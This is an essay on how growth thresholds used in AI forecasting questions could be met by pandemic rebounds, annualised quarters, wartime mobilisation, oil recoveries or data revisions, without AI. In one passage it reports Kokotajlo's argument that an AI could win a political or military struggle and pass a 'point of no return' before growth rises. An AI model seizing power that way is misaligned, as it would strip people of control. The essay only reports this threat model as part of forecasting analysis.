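# How Growth Thresholds in AI Forecasting Questions Could Be Met Without AI

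## Why forecasters use economic growth to define advanced AI

A growth threshold is a rate or level of economic growth that decides a forecasting question when an economy reaches it. AI forecasters use such thresholds because "advanced AI" has no agreed definition, whereas statistical offices publish output figures every year. A typical question is whether world output will grow by 30% or more in a single year before some date. Forecasters assume that only AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution could push growth that high, so they would take a "yes" as a sign that such AI had arrived.

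But output also jumps when countries recover from slumps or discover oil, or when statisticians change how they measure it. A question that mentions only growth then resolves "yes" regardless of what AI has done.

### Output, prices and the written rule

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total income that people and firms earn by producing goods and services in a territory over some period, usually a quarter or a year. This definition is close to the World Bank's, which Our World in Data's *GDP growth (annual %)* (2026) reproduces. Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up spending, incomes, or the value each industry adds to the inputs it buys. Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of all countries' GDP. It was about $106 trillion in 2023, according to Worldometer's *Global Real GDP*, a compilation of World Bank data.

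That $106 trillion is a nominal figure, which means it values output at the prices of the year in which it was produced. Nominal output rises when prices rise, even if nobody makes anything more. To measure real growth, statisticians value every year's output at the prices of one base year (2015 in the World Bank's series), so that only changes in quantity count.

Nominal and real growth can differ widely. According to Worldometer, nominal world output in dollars rose by 22% in 1973, while real output rose by 6.4%. Inflation and a falling dollar account for the difference. A question with a 20% threshold that omitted the word "real" would therefore have resolved "yes" that year. In 2015, real output grew by 3.1%, but nominal output fell by almost 6% because a stronger dollar reduced the dollar value of other countries' production.

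Real growth is still an estimate. According to the World Bank's notes, as given by Our World in Data, statisticians often estimate the output of services, including most of government, from wages or the number of employees. An office that doubled its useful work with the same staff might then show no growth.

A forecast also needs a rule for deciding who was right. On Metaculus, a website where users put probabilities on future events, whoever writes a question specifies what has to happen, by when, and which source will be used to check. The two parties to a private bet agree on the same things. When the time comes, someone checks the source and decides whether the stated conditions were met. This decision is called the question's resolution.

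Resolvers are supposed to apply a question's text literally. People who stake money or a reputation on a forecast want to know in advance what will count, and betting would be hard if the resolver could overrule the text for missing the question's point. Suppose the question is whether real GWP will grow by at least 30% in any calendar year up to 2040, according to the World Bank. The resolver checks the World Bank's table, which contains nothing about AI, for a figure of 30% or more.

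### Cotra's tenfold acceleration

The usual source of the 20–30% figure is Ajeya Cotra. In September 2020, when she was a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), she released her *Draft report on AI timelines*. According to the research group Epoch AI, the report tries to estimate when an AI project could obtain enough computation to train a "transformative" model. This required Cotra to define "transformative".

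Her answer was software with "as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution". The Metaculus user nostramus, who built a forecasting question around this definition, quotes it at length, including the part that quantifies "profound". Gross world product grew roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 and roughly 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. By analogy, transformative AI (TAI) is software that would cause another tenfold acceleration if people used it everywhere it was profitable. The world economy now grows at 2–3% a year, so TAI would have to raise that to 20–30%.

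Compounding makes the change bigger than it may sound:

| Annual growth | Years for output to double | Output after four years (start = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 35 | 1.08 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.13 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 2.07 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 2.86 |

Cotra therefore explains that if someone develops TAI in year Y, the world economy will more than double by year Y + 4. Growth at the low end of her range would barely achieve this. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 episode of the AXRP podcast, she put the same idea in terms of doubling time, which would fall from 25 years to two and a half. This version is slightly more demanding, since doubling in two and a half years takes growth of about 32% a year.

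Cotra told AXRP that she and her colleagues defined advanced AI by its effect on GDP because they cared about the size of its effect on the world. This let them avoid settling whether the AI would be one program or many, or whether it could have feelings. Daniel Filan, the host, objected that a definition that said so little about the software might leave people unsure what they were forecasting. Cotra agreed that it lacked concreteness, and said that they used more specific pictures when they thought about strategy.

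The obvious alternative term, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), has become vague. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Cotra described a panel in New York whose moderator asked whether AGI, defined as AI that can do everything humans can do, was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight of about ten panellists raised their hands. A little later, eight panellists said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra pressed some of them on how both could be true, they fell back on asking what AGI really means and suggested that we more or less have it already.

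A growth figure is much harder to retreat from in that way. It also bears directly on what people disagree about. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, said informed estimates of AI's peak effect range from an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth to an economy growing by 1,000% a year or more. When views are that far apart, even a crude statistic could eventually show that one side was wrong, which makes growth attractive to anyone who wants to bet.

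### What the statistic leaves out

Cotra's definition requires that the software would cause the acceleration under certain conditions, even if those conditions never hold. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she explained that she meant the date on which developers have systems that would speed up growth tenfold if they sold them in a free market. If they instead kept the systems, perhaps for military advantage, the world would have transformative AI without the growth.

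A gross world product (GWP) series records how much the world produced, but not why production changed or what would have happened if people had used some technology differently.

Writers who restate the definition tend to drop both parts. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the same grant-maker, Davidson (2021) describes Cotra's TAI as AI that drives GWP to grow at about 20–30% a year. This paraphrase keeps the cause but omits the condition about profitable use. Davidson's own term, "explosive growth", omits the cause as well, since it means only GWP growth above 30% a year.

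This matters little for Davidson's purpose. He wanted to know whether ordinary economic forecasts were a good reason to dismiss Cotra's dates, and he reasoned that if growth were sure to stay near 3% until 2100, there could be no TAI this century. That inference, from no explosive growth to no TAI, holds as long as people would put the AI to work. A forecaster who treats a growth question as a question about AI makes the reverse inference, from explosive growth to TAI. This requires the premise that only AI could have produced the growth, which a question's criteria seldom state.

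Cotra raised a version of this problem in the Future of Life Institute interview. One simple way to forecast TAI is to fit a curve to past world growth and extend it. She warned that anyone who does this could unknowingly be forecasting something else, such as mind uploading, in which human minds run on computers, much faster than before, with no AI involved.

### The record since 1960

The further a threshold lies above ordinary growth, the harder it is to cross without AI. According to the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026), the world economy grew by 2.8% in 2023, 2.9% in 2024 and an estimated 2.9% in 2025, with 2.5% forecast for 2026. These figures weight each country by its output at market exchange rates. Weighting by purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for price differences between countries, gives poorer and faster-growing countries more weight and raises the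 2025 figure to 3.5%. The International Monetary Fund's October forecast of 3.1% for 2026, reported in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), also uses PPP weights. A threshold of ten times 2025 growth would therefore be 29% using market exchange rates and 35% using PPP.

Real world output grew by an average of 3.4% a year from 1962 to 2023, according to Worldometer. The highest figure was 6.57%, in 1964. About a third of that was population growth, which was 2.25% that year and has since dropped below 1%. Growth exceeded 6% in only two other years, 1973 (6.40%) and 2021 (6.35%), the latter during the recovery from the pandemic. Output fell only in 2009, by 1.3%, and in 2020, by 2.9%. Trading Economics' *World Full Year GDP Growth*, which starts in 1961, has the same peak, rounded to 6.6%, and the World Bank's figures for 2024 and 2025 are far lower.

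World growth of 20% in a year would be three times the rate in 1964, the best year in more than six decades, and 30% would be more than four and a half times that rate. That margin is wide, but it shrinks when a question's author lowers the threshold to catch AI's effects early. A world threshold of 8% is less than one and a half percentage points above the 1964 rate. A question about a single country may have no margin at all, since small economies such as Guyana's have grown more than 30% in a year from oil alone.

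### False positives

A false positive is a question that resolves "yes" even though AI did not cause the growth. The resolver may have applied the criteria correctly, since growth did reach the threshold. The error is in what people then conclude about AI.

The opposite error, where advanced AI arrives but growth stays below the threshold, has had more attention. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that AI could carry the world past a "point of no return", after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, years before GWP growth speeds up. An AI might need less time to win a political or military struggle than to rebuild the world's factories, so it could win before a growth question resolved "yes".

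Kokotajlo also considered whether something other than AI, such as space mining, fusion power or 3D printing, might accelerate GWP, and thought it very unlikely within the next twenty years or so. His list is reasonable for a lasting acceleration of the whole world economy, and his conclusion is hard to fault. But a threshold question can usually be met by one year's growth figure, sometimes for only one country, and new technology is not the only thing that can raise growth that much.

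Growth can look high because an economy is recovering from a very bad year. An economy can have a real boom caused by something other than AI, such as an oilfield or a war. Measured output can also jump while actual production barely changes, because companies move assets between countries on paper or a statistical office revises its accounts.

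## The pandemic rebound of 2020 and 2021

In the third quarter of 2020 the US economy grew at an annualized rate of about 33%, the fastest in a quarterly series that begins in 1947. Restaurants, shops and dental practices had reopened after the spring lockdowns. Output was still lower than before the pandemic, and AI played no part in the rise. A prediction of "30% growth" that didn't specify how to measure it could have been counted as correct.

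The figure is so large partly because growth was measured from an unusually bad period, which is called a base effect. It is also annualized, as is usual in the United States, so it shows how much the economy would have grown if it had kept up that quarter's pace for a full year.

### Falling and climbing back

Let output start at 100 and fall by a fraction *d*, which leaves 100(1 − *d*). A return to 100 regains exactly what the economy lost, 100*d*, but the growth rate divides that gain by the smaller amount left after the fall:

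growth on full recovery = *d* / (1 − *d*)

Recovering fully from a small fall in output takes growth only slightly larger than the fall, such as 3.1% after a 3% fall. But a 13% fall requires 15% growth, a 23% fall requires 30%, and a 50% fall requires 100%.

Someone writing a question can calculate the fall from which a full recovery would meet the growth threshold. For a threshold of *g*, that fall is *g*/(1 + *g*). It is 7.4% for a threshold of 8%, 16.7% for 20%, and 23.1% for 30%.

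After a deep enough slump, a country can meet a growth threshold without fully recovering. The Maldives, which depends heavily on tourism, lost 32.9% of its output in 2020 and grew by 37.5% in 2021. A question about whether any country would grow by 30% in a year could have resolved "yes" on that figure, although the Maldives was still producing almost 8% less than in 2019. The table shows this and other cases, using growth rates from the World Bank. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

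| Economy | Change in 2020 | Growth in 2021 | Growth needed to regain 2019 output | 2021 output compared with 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maldives | −32.9% | 37.5% | 49.0% | −7.7% |
| Turks and Caicos Islands | −33.8% | 29.6% | 51.1% | −14.2% |
| Macao | −54.4% | 22.5% | 119.3% | −44.1% |
| Monaco | −13.2% | 22.2% | 15.2% | +6.1% |
| India | −5.8% | 9.7% | 6.2% | +3.3% |
| United States | −2.2% | 6.1% | 2.2% | +3.8% |

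The three fastest-growing economies in the table are the only ones whose output had not recovered to its 2019 level. Macao, which depends on casino visitors, is the extreme case. Its output in 2021 was still only 56% of the 2019 level, even after growing 22.5% that year. A full recovery over the next year would have counted as 79% growth.

Macao also shows that a longer window does not fully solve the problem. Cotra's test for transformative AI requires output to more than double within four years. After a fall of 54.4%, a full recovery more than doubles output, so a rebound could meet the test if it took no more than four years. A doubling test for a single economy therefore needs a rule about which starting years are allowed.

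### Annualised quarters

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, or BEA, which compiles the US national accounts, publishes most quarterly changes at annual rates. If output changes by a fraction *q* over one quarter, the annualised rate is

(1 + *q*)⁴ − 1

BEA reports quarterly GDP growth at an annual rate, which is how much output would change in a year if it kept changing at the same pace for four quarters. It does this to make growth rates easier to compare. A reader who knows that GDP grew by 3.0% last year can see that an annual rate of 3.6% is faster, which is harder to see from the equivalent quarterly figure of 0.9%.

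Annualizing a quarterly growth rate works well when one quarter is a fair guide to the next. In 2020 it wasn't, because nobody expected the economy to shrink by 9%, or grow by 7.4%, for four quarters in a row. BEA reports some volatile series, such as corporate profits, at quarterly rates because annualized rates may mislead, but it still annualized GDP growth in 2020.

The table gives the US figures as they stood on 29 October, when BEA published *Gross Domestic Product, Third Quarter of 2020 (Advance Estimate)* (2020). The levels are again derived by arithmetic.

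| Quarter | Change over the quarter | Annualised rate | Level (end of 2019 = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October–December 2019 | | | 100 |
| January–March 2020 | −1.3% | −5.0% | 98.7 |
| April–June 2020 | −9.0% | −31.4% | 89.8 |
| July–September 2020 | +7.4% | +33.1% | 96.5 |

After the summer rebound, output was still 3.5% below its level at the end of 2019, though the annualised rates alone might suggest that the summer had more than made up for the spring. This is partly because compounding makes annualised gains larger and annualised losses smaller. Multiplying the summer's 7.4% gain by four gives 29.6%, but compounding it over four quarters gives 33.1%. For the spring's 9.0% loss, the corresponding figures are 36% and 31.4%.

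The day before the release, *Third Quarter GDP Will Paint Misleading Picture of Recovery* (2020), a brief from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, calculated how much growth a real recovery would require. The *d*/(1 − *d*) rule also holds for annualised rates if each rate covers one quarter. Undoing a fall of 31.4% therefore required a rise of 45.8%, and undoing the first quarter's loss as well required 53.4%. The committee published the brief because an election was days away and President Trump's campaign was already running advertisements that claimed the "fastest GDP growth in history".

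Annualising makes a threshold far easier to meet. For a rebound to produce 30% growth in annual output, the economy has to shrink by 23.1% in one year and recover fully in the next. To produce a 30% annualised quarterly rate, it has to shrink by only 6.3% in one quarter and recover fully in the next.

US real disposable income, which is what households have left after tax, adjusted for inflation, rose at an annual rate of 46.6% in the second quarter of 2020 because the government had sent out relief payments and raised unemployment benefits. Output was collapsing at the time, so a forecasting question that treated rapid growth in household income as a sign of an AI boom would have given a false positive in the worst quarter on record.

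The estimates for both quarters were also revised. BEA (2020) first put the second-quarter fall at 32.9%, then at 31.7%, then at 31.4%. For the third quarter, BEA's *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), Corporate Profits (Revised), and GDP by Industry* (2020) raised the increase to 33.4%. BEA's *Table 1.17.1. Percent Change From Preceding Period in Real Gross Domestic Product*, last revised in May 2026, now gives −28.0% and +34.9% for the two quarters, the lowest and highest values since 1947. Annualising magnifies revisions. The second-quarter fall has shrunk by about one percentage point at the quarterly rate, but by more than three at the annual rate. A question with a threshold of 34% would have resolved "no" on the first release and "yes" on today's table, so the criteria need to specify which release counts.

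### The question that changed in time

A Metaculus question on whether the United States would set a new growth record before 2030 came close to resolving "yes" because of the 2020 rebound. Manifold's *Will the US set a new annual GDP growth rate record high*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market, preserves the full wording.

The question's first version resolved "yes" if annualised quarterly growth exceeded 13.4%, which takes growth of 3.2% in a single quarter. An edit on 22 February 2019 changed the test to require that real GDP for a whole year exceed the previous year's by more than 8.7%, the growth rate in 1950.

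Twenty months later, BEA published its 33.1% figure. Under the first version, the question would have resolved "yes" that day, with growth almost 20 percentage points above the threshold. Forecasters who had given a low probability because they expected no technological boom before 2030 would have received bad scores due to the pandemic. The edit prevented this by luck, since COVID-19 was unknown in February 2019. The edit note gives no reason for the change.

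The new test held up in 2021, when the US economy grew by 6.1% over the year. A calendar-year figure adds up four quarters, which dilutes the effect of a single very bad one. Output was about 10% below its pre-pandemic level in the spring of 2020, but the total for the year fell by only 2.2%.

Even so, the edited question was less safe than that makes it look. The *d*/(1 − *d*) rule covers a return to the old level, and economies normally aim higher than that, because population and productivity keep growing during a slump. If output would otherwise have grown at a trend rate *t*, and the economy gets all the way back to that trend in the year after the fall, then

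growth on return to trend = (1 + *t*)² / (1 − *d*) − 1

In October 2020, private forecasters cited by the Joint Economic Committee expected US output to fall by 4% over the year. If they had been right and the economy had then returned fully to a 2% trend, growth in 2021 would have been 8.4%. With a 2.2% trend, it would have been 8.8%, enough to resolve the question "yes". The question stayed open because the recession was milder than the forecasters expected.

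Even after the edit, the background text wrongly describes 8.7% as an all-time high. BEA's annual series, which starts in 1930, has a maximum of 18.9%, from the Second World War. The record low in the same sentence is from a single quarter of 2009. The sentence mixes annual and quarterly figures, and whoever wrote it may have picked the original threshold in the same way. A resolver who follows the criteria will use 8.7%, regardless of what the title says about a record.

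In January 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will the US set a new annual GDP growth rate record high* was 20%, from 149 forecasters. That is high for a country whose growth has rarely been much above 3% in recent decades. Some of that probability may reflect hopes for AI, and some may reflect the chance of another deep slump followed by a rebound, but the forecast doesn't separate the two.

The rebound has also affected a related question, Metaculus' *What will be the highest level of annual GDP growth* (2020), which asks for the highest US growth in any year before 2030. The forecasters' estimate is 6.05%, almost exactly the growth rate in 2021, so they seem to expect that no later year will beat the rebound. Even if AI lifted US growth to 5%, about double its usual rate, the answer would not change.

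### The world in 2021

A recession in one country usually has little effect on world output, because other countries keep growing. The pandemic hit nearly every country at once. According to the World Bank, output per person fell in close to 90% of economies in 2020, compared with 60% in 2009, during the financial crisis. The base effect therefore showed up in world output too.

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) reports that world output, with countries weighted at market exchange rates, fell by 3.0% in 2020 and grew by 6.5% in 2021. Output in 2021 was therefore 3.3% above its 2019 peak (0.970 × 1.065 = 1.033), a two-year increase that would have been unremarkable for a single year.

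In a comment on Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, a user supposed that the world economy grew by 9% in 2021, so a 30% threshold would require roughly three times as much growth. Matthew Barnett, who created the question and researches AI and economic growth, replied that he believed growth measured from the previous peak was only 2.6%.

World Bank data now give a higher figure than Barnett's. In the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the World*, output per person was 1.5% higher in 2021 than in 2019. The world's population grew by nearly 2% over those two years, so total output rose by a little over 3%. Barnett's figure fits data from a few years ago. UNCTAD's *World output growth, 1991–2023*, a table from the UN's trade and development body with estimates from early 2023, has −3.2% for 2020 and 5.9% for 2021, or 2.5% over the two years. Later revisions raised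 the two-year total by less than a percentage point, too little to affect a question with a 30% growth threshold.

The base effect is easier to see in output per person than in total output, where population growth hides part of the fall. The World Bank counts five global recessions since 1960, defined as years in which world output per person fell. The growth rates below are calculated from the World Bank's yearly levels of output per person.

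| Recession year | Change that year | Growth the year after | Growth from the previous peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | −1.2% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 1982 | −1.4% | 0.7% | −0.7% |
| 1991 | −0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 2009 | −2.5% | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| 2020 | −3.8% | 5.5% | 1.5% |

World output per person grew 5.5% in 2021, the highest rate in the series and well above the 4.4% of 1964. A question about whether it would grow at a record rate would have resolved "yes". But output per person in 2021 was only 1.5% above its 2019 peak, a smaller gain over two years than the 1.9% averaged in a single year since 1960.

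There is very little risk that a rebound alone would meet the 20% or 30% growth thresholds that AI forecasters use. World output would have to fall by about 17% or 23%, respectively, in one year and recover completely in the next. In 2020, the worst recession since the Second World War, it fell by 3%. A catastrophe large enough to cause such a fall is conceivable, but a full recovery within twelve months is much harder to imagine.

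World growth fell short of 8% in 2021, but a faster rollout of vaccines might have been enough to push it over. UNCTAD puts average world growth from 2015 to 2019 at 3.0%. If the world economy had returned fully to that trend in 2021, after shrinking by 3% in 2020, it would have grown by 9.4% that year. It grew by 6.5% because the recovery was incomplete. The World Bank estimates that world output per person was still about 1% below its pre-pandemic trend in 2025. If growth had passed 8% in 2021, the rebound would have met the threshold of a question that used 8% growth to detect the early effects of AI.

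### Measuring from the previous peak

The usual repair is to change the starting point. Peak-relative growth compares output with the highest level in any earlier period:

peak-relative growth = output now / highest earlier output − 1

Growth measured from an economy's level before a downturn is zero once output returns to that level, however far it fell, and negative until then.

In 2020, economists were already comparing output with its previous peak. *Q3 Preview* (Calculated Risk, 2020), a post on a widely read economics blog, plotted US output this way because forecasts of 15% to 25% annualised growth for the third quarter were circulating. It showed that even 25% growth would leave output about 5.5% below the peak, compared with 4.0% at the bottom of the 2007–2009 recession. Actual annualised growth that quarter was 33.1%, which still left output 3.5% below the peak. The Maldives' 37.5%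 growth left its output 7.7% below its previous peak.

Barnett's question requires world output to exceed 130% of its highest earlier level, and a 2026 bet between the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill also has a clause about the previous peak. Comparing output with its previous peak also excludes growth during recoveries from wars, but only until output regains its old level.

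Once output passes its old peak, all further growth counts toward the threshold, including ordinary growth that the slump delayed. If an economy with a 3% trend dips for one year and then returns to trend, it will be 6.1% above its old peak, which looks like a doubling of its growth rate. A longer slump leaves more delayed growth to count in the year the economy catches up. A sudden return to trend would count as 19% growth after five years below the peak, and 30% after eight. The world economy has not had a slump like that since the World Bank's series began, and economies rarely make up so much ground at once, but the possibility deserves some thought for a single country with a threshold of 10% or 15%.

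An economy can also rebound past its previous peak. Monaco's grew 22.2% in 2021, which was mostly recovery but left output 6.1% above that peak. Measuring growth from the previous peak excludes the recovery but still counts the 6.1%, whatever caused it.

The method also doesn't adjust for inflation, so a question still needs the word "real". In current dollars, the IMF's figure for world output in 2021 was 11% above its earlier peak, but real output was up by only 3.3%. The question also needs to say "calendar year", because a 2% rise above the old peak in a single quarter could otherwise be annualised to 8.2%.

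The repair can make growth caused by AI harder to detect. Suppose that AI disrupts an economy so badly that output falls by 20%, and then raises it by 50% the following year. Output ends up only 20% above its old peak, so a question with a 30% threshold stays open despite the 50% growth. If the boom continues, the question resolves a year late, which is a minor problem. If the boom stops there, it goes undetected.

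Measuring growth from the previous peak makes no difference when the growth starts from a record level. If an economy at its peak discovers oil or mobilises for war, there is no recovery to subtract.

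## War: mobilisation, collapse and reconstruction

US output grew by 17.7% in 1941, 18.9% in 1942 and 17.0% in 1943. These are the three highest figures in DBnomics' *Gross domestic product*, a copy of the BEA's annual series. The 1942 figure is 1.1 percentage points below 20%, where Cotra's range for transformative AI begins.

War can produce growth like this in two ways. A government can put idle people and factories to work making weapons, raising output above its previous peak. Or fighting can wreck an economy, which grows very fast from a low level once the fighting stops.

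### The American mobilisation of 1941–1943

The table compares wartime growth with growth in some other strong years. The last two columns are calculated from output levels in FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* and population figures in FRED's *Population*. FRED is the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and both series come from the BEA.

| Year | Real growth | Growth per person | Growth from the previous peak |
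| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1936 | 12.9% | 12.2% | 0.3% |
| 1939 | 8.0% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| 1940 | 8.8% | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| 1941 | 17.7% | 16.6% | 17.7% |
| 1942 | 18.9% | 17.6% | 18.9% |
| 1943 | 17.0% | 15.4% | 17.0% |
| 1950 | 8.7% | 6.9% | −2.6% |

In 1936 the peak-relative rule works as intended. The economy grew by 12.9%, but this barely took it past its 1929 level, so almost none of the growth counts. The rule would also exclude 1950, the year that set the 8.7% benchmark in Metaculus' question about a US growth record, because output was still below its 1944 peak. The rule makes no difference in the war years, because each year from 1940 to 1943 followed a record year. Using output per person doesn't help much either, since it lowers the growth rate by only one or two percentage points.

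A rule that required fast growth for two or three years running would not have excluded the boom either, which lasted three years. Output rose by 64% from 1940 to 1943.

The rule fails because an economy can pass its old peak and still have a lot of slack. In 1940 the United States produced 20% more than in 1929, but its population had grown by 8% and 14.6% of the civilian labour force was officially unemployed. *Wartime Prosperity?* (Higgs, 1992) reports that by 1944 unemployment had fallen to 1.2%, the share of people aged 14 and over in civilian work had risen from 47.6% to 57.9%, and the average working week in manufacturing had lengthened from 38.1 hours to 45.2. Employment rose as teenagers left school to work, women took paid jobs and older people came out of retirement.

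If every industry had lengthened its week as much as manufacturing did, those last two changes would have raised civilian hours per person by about 44%. Output per person rose by 69% over the same four years. The armed forces also grew by almost 11 million people, whose pay the official figures count as output. The government financed two-thirds of investment in manufacturing plant and equipment. The Conversable Economist blog post *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) also emphasises that labour and capital inputs jumped along with output. A threshold for output per hour worked would therefore have been much harder to meet than one for total output.

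Perhaps half of the growth in 1941 was a civilian recovery from the Depression that the peak-relative rule no longer caught. Higgs's series, which excludes all military spending, still grew by 9.8% that year. Manufacturing output doubled between 1938 and 1941, according to Conversable Economist, although the United States entered the war only in December 1941.

This would be hard to repeat in a country near full employment, which would have far fewer idle people to put to work. But it could happen again in a country with high unemployment, so a single country could meet a 15% growth threshold without AI.

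### How to price a tank

To add up tanks, haircuts and bread, statisticians multiply each quantity by a price. This makes sense if prices reflect what buyers are willing to pay and what it costs to make things. During the war they often didn't, because the government capped prices, rationed goods, stopped the production of new cars and decided how many weapons it wanted. Many of the weapons hadn't existed before the war, so they had no pre-war price.

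The results depend heavily on how statisticians handle this. The growth rates below are calculated from index numbers Higgs collected. They measure growth in gross national product (GNP), which counts the output of a country's residents instead of output produced on its territory.

| Estimate of real GNP | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official, 1990 version | 17.6% | 18.8% | 18.1% |
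| Official, 1975 version | 16.0% | 12.9% | 13.2% |
| John Kendrick | 17.3% | 13.1% | 10.4% |
| Simon Kuznets, revised after the war | 11.7% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Kuznets' peacetime concept | 11.7% | −2.9% | −0.5% |
| Without any military spending | 9.8% | −9.2% | −5.7% |

So in 1942 the American economy grew by 19%, or by 4%, or shrank by 9%.

Kuznets, a pioneer of national accounting, thought the official figures did not adjust enough for wartime inflation and the falling relative price of munitions. His revised series also leaves out the pay and subsistence of the armed forces. His stricter peacetime concept counts government spending only if it provides something for consumers or adds to the stock of capital, in which he includes durable military equipment. Higgs would go further and remove all military spending, because he sees defence as a cost of keeping the economy running, like maintenance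 on a building. On this view, a country that has to spend more on defence is no richer for it.

The economist J.R. Vernon disagreed in 1994, arguing that war goods belong in output because the country needed them to preserve itself and its institutions (quoted in dkuehn, 2012, *J.R. Vernon on R. Higgs and WWII*). The blogger dkuehn didn't think this really engaged with Higgs' reasoning. But Kuznets had accepted much the same argument for a war of national survival, provided that nobody extended it to ordinary public spending.

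Higgs is persuasive about living standards. Using a price index that corrects for some of the hidden inflation, he finds that consumption per person fell by about 6% between 1941 and 1943. It then rose by 18% in 1946, when GDP fell by 11.6% according to the BEA. He is less persuasive about whether the country produced more. American factories made 297,000 aircraft and 86,338 tanks in five years, which counts as production regardless of their value to consumers. Correcting the price index doesn't eliminate the boom either. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz estimated that the official index understated prices by 7.7% in 1944, when measured output was 77% higher than in 1940.

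Whoever resolves a growth question will use the official table and won't have to take a side, but that table also changes. A question about whether growth in 1942 exceeded 15% would have resolved "no" on the 1975 version and "yes" on the 1990 version.

### Collapse and recovery in Kuwait, Bosnia and Libya

Growth after a collapse can be several times higher than anything mobilisation has produced in the United States. Kuwait's economy grew by 82.8% in 1992, after the Iraqi occupation of August 1990 to February 1991, according to IMF figures in CEIC's *Kuwait Forecast*. Bosnia and Herzegovina's grew by 89.0% in 1996, the first full year of peace, according to TradingView's *Bosnia and Herzegovina Full Year GDP Growth*. Macrotrends' *Libya GDP Growth Rate 1961-2025* shows that Libya's economy grew by 86.8% in 2012, after the war that overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, and by 153.5% in 2021, after armed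 groups had shut the country's oil ports for much of 2020.

| Country and recovery year | Fall beforehand | Growth in the recovery year | Growth needed to regain the earlier level | Output compared with the earlier level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kuwait, 1992 | −41.0% | 82.8% | 69.5% | +7.8% (1990) |
| Bosnia, 1996 | over −80% | 89.0% | over 400% | about −62% (pre-war) |
| Libya, 2012 | −50.3% | 86.8% | 101.4% | −7.2% (2010) |
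| Libya, 2021 | −58.3% | 153.5% | 139.9% | +5.7% (2019) |

The last two columns are calculated, and the Bosnian row assumes that output in 1995 was about a fifth of its pre-war level. Any of these figures would be enough for a "yes" on a question about whether any country will grow by 30% in a year.

Kuwait and Libya recovered so quickly because they sell oil, and a country can restart an oilfield much faster than it can rebuild a city. The IMF's *Mission Concluding Statement* puts Libya's output before the 2011 war at about 1.77 million barrels a day. MEED's *New law threatens Libya's economy* (2013) gives figures of 480,000 barrels a day in 2011 and 1.45 million in 2012. Oil and gas accounted for more than 80% of national product, so tripling oil output was bound to produce very high growth.

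Economies are hard to measure during a civil war, and Libya's GDP figures have changed a lot. The IMF first estimated that GDP fell by 60% in 2011. In early 2013 it put growth in 2012 at more than 100%, as Naharnet's *IMF: Libya Tops 100% Growth in 2012* reported. Macrotrends' later figures are a fall of 50.3% in 2011 and a rise of 86.8% in 2012. A question about whether any economy would double in a year would have resolved "yes" on the IMF's estimate and "no" on the later figure.

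Libya in 2021 also shows why a peak-relative rule has to refer to the highest level of output in any earlier year, rather than to the last year before the latest slump, which may itself have been a bad one. Output in 2021 was 5.7% above its 2019 level, but Libya had never got back to its 2010 level. Multiplying together the annual growth rates in Macrotrends puts output in 2021 about 19% below 2010, despite growth of 153.5% that year. The same problem affects Kuwait, where output in 1990 already included five months of occupation, so the 7.8% in the table probably overstates the recovery.

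Bosnia, like Macao in 2020, had a slump deep enough for a rebound to double output within four years. Its output fell to less than 20% of the pre-war level and recovered to 60% by 1999, according to a World Bank evaluation. That is roughly a tripling in four years, or about 32% average annual growth. Bosnia therefore passed both Cotra's test of doubling within four years and a test of 30% average growth while still producing 40% less than before the war. A later report by FES, a German political foundation, found that a return to the pre-war level of GDP "has proven elusive".

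Economists disagree about whether full recovery is normal. In one standard theory of growth, a country that loses buildings and machines rebuilds them and returns to its old growth path. In other theories, the damage can last. *Macroeconomic Expectations in a War* (Gorodnichenko and Vasudevan, 2025) cites evidence for both. One study found that American bombing in Vietnam had few long-term effects on the areas it hit, while another found that the effects of war on development can last a very long time.

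Gorodnichenko and Vasudevan's own work uses professional forecasts for Ukraine and Russia. Soon after the full-scale invasion of 2022, forecasters expected Ukraine to lose output worth 193% of its 2021 GDP over six years, but they expected little permanent slowdown in its growth. Gorodnichenko and Vasudevan think forecasters expected so little slowdown because of the prospect of rapid reconstruction. The forecasters may have expected a short war. Still, anyone who writes a growth question about Ukraine should allow for a few years of very high growth after the war ends.

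### Christiano's doubling criterion

All of these economies are small, and even a threefold rise in one of them would barely raise world output. A rebound matters for a question about gross world product only if much of the world collapses first.

One well-known criterion could be met this way. In February 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano set out to define a "slow takeoff", in which AI's influence on the world grows fairly gradually from little to overwhelming. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), he proposed that takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it doubles in any one-year interval. He expected the same pattern at other speeds, such as a doubling in eight years before a doubling in two. He reasoned that AI good enough to produce growth of, say, 50% a year would come some years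 before AI that could double the economy in one.

Christiano's four-year doubling of world output requires average growth of 18.9% a year. The US economy grew that fast in 1942, but in its best four years, from 1939 to 1943, output rose by 78%, so the whole world growing as fast as wartime America would still have missed the threshold.

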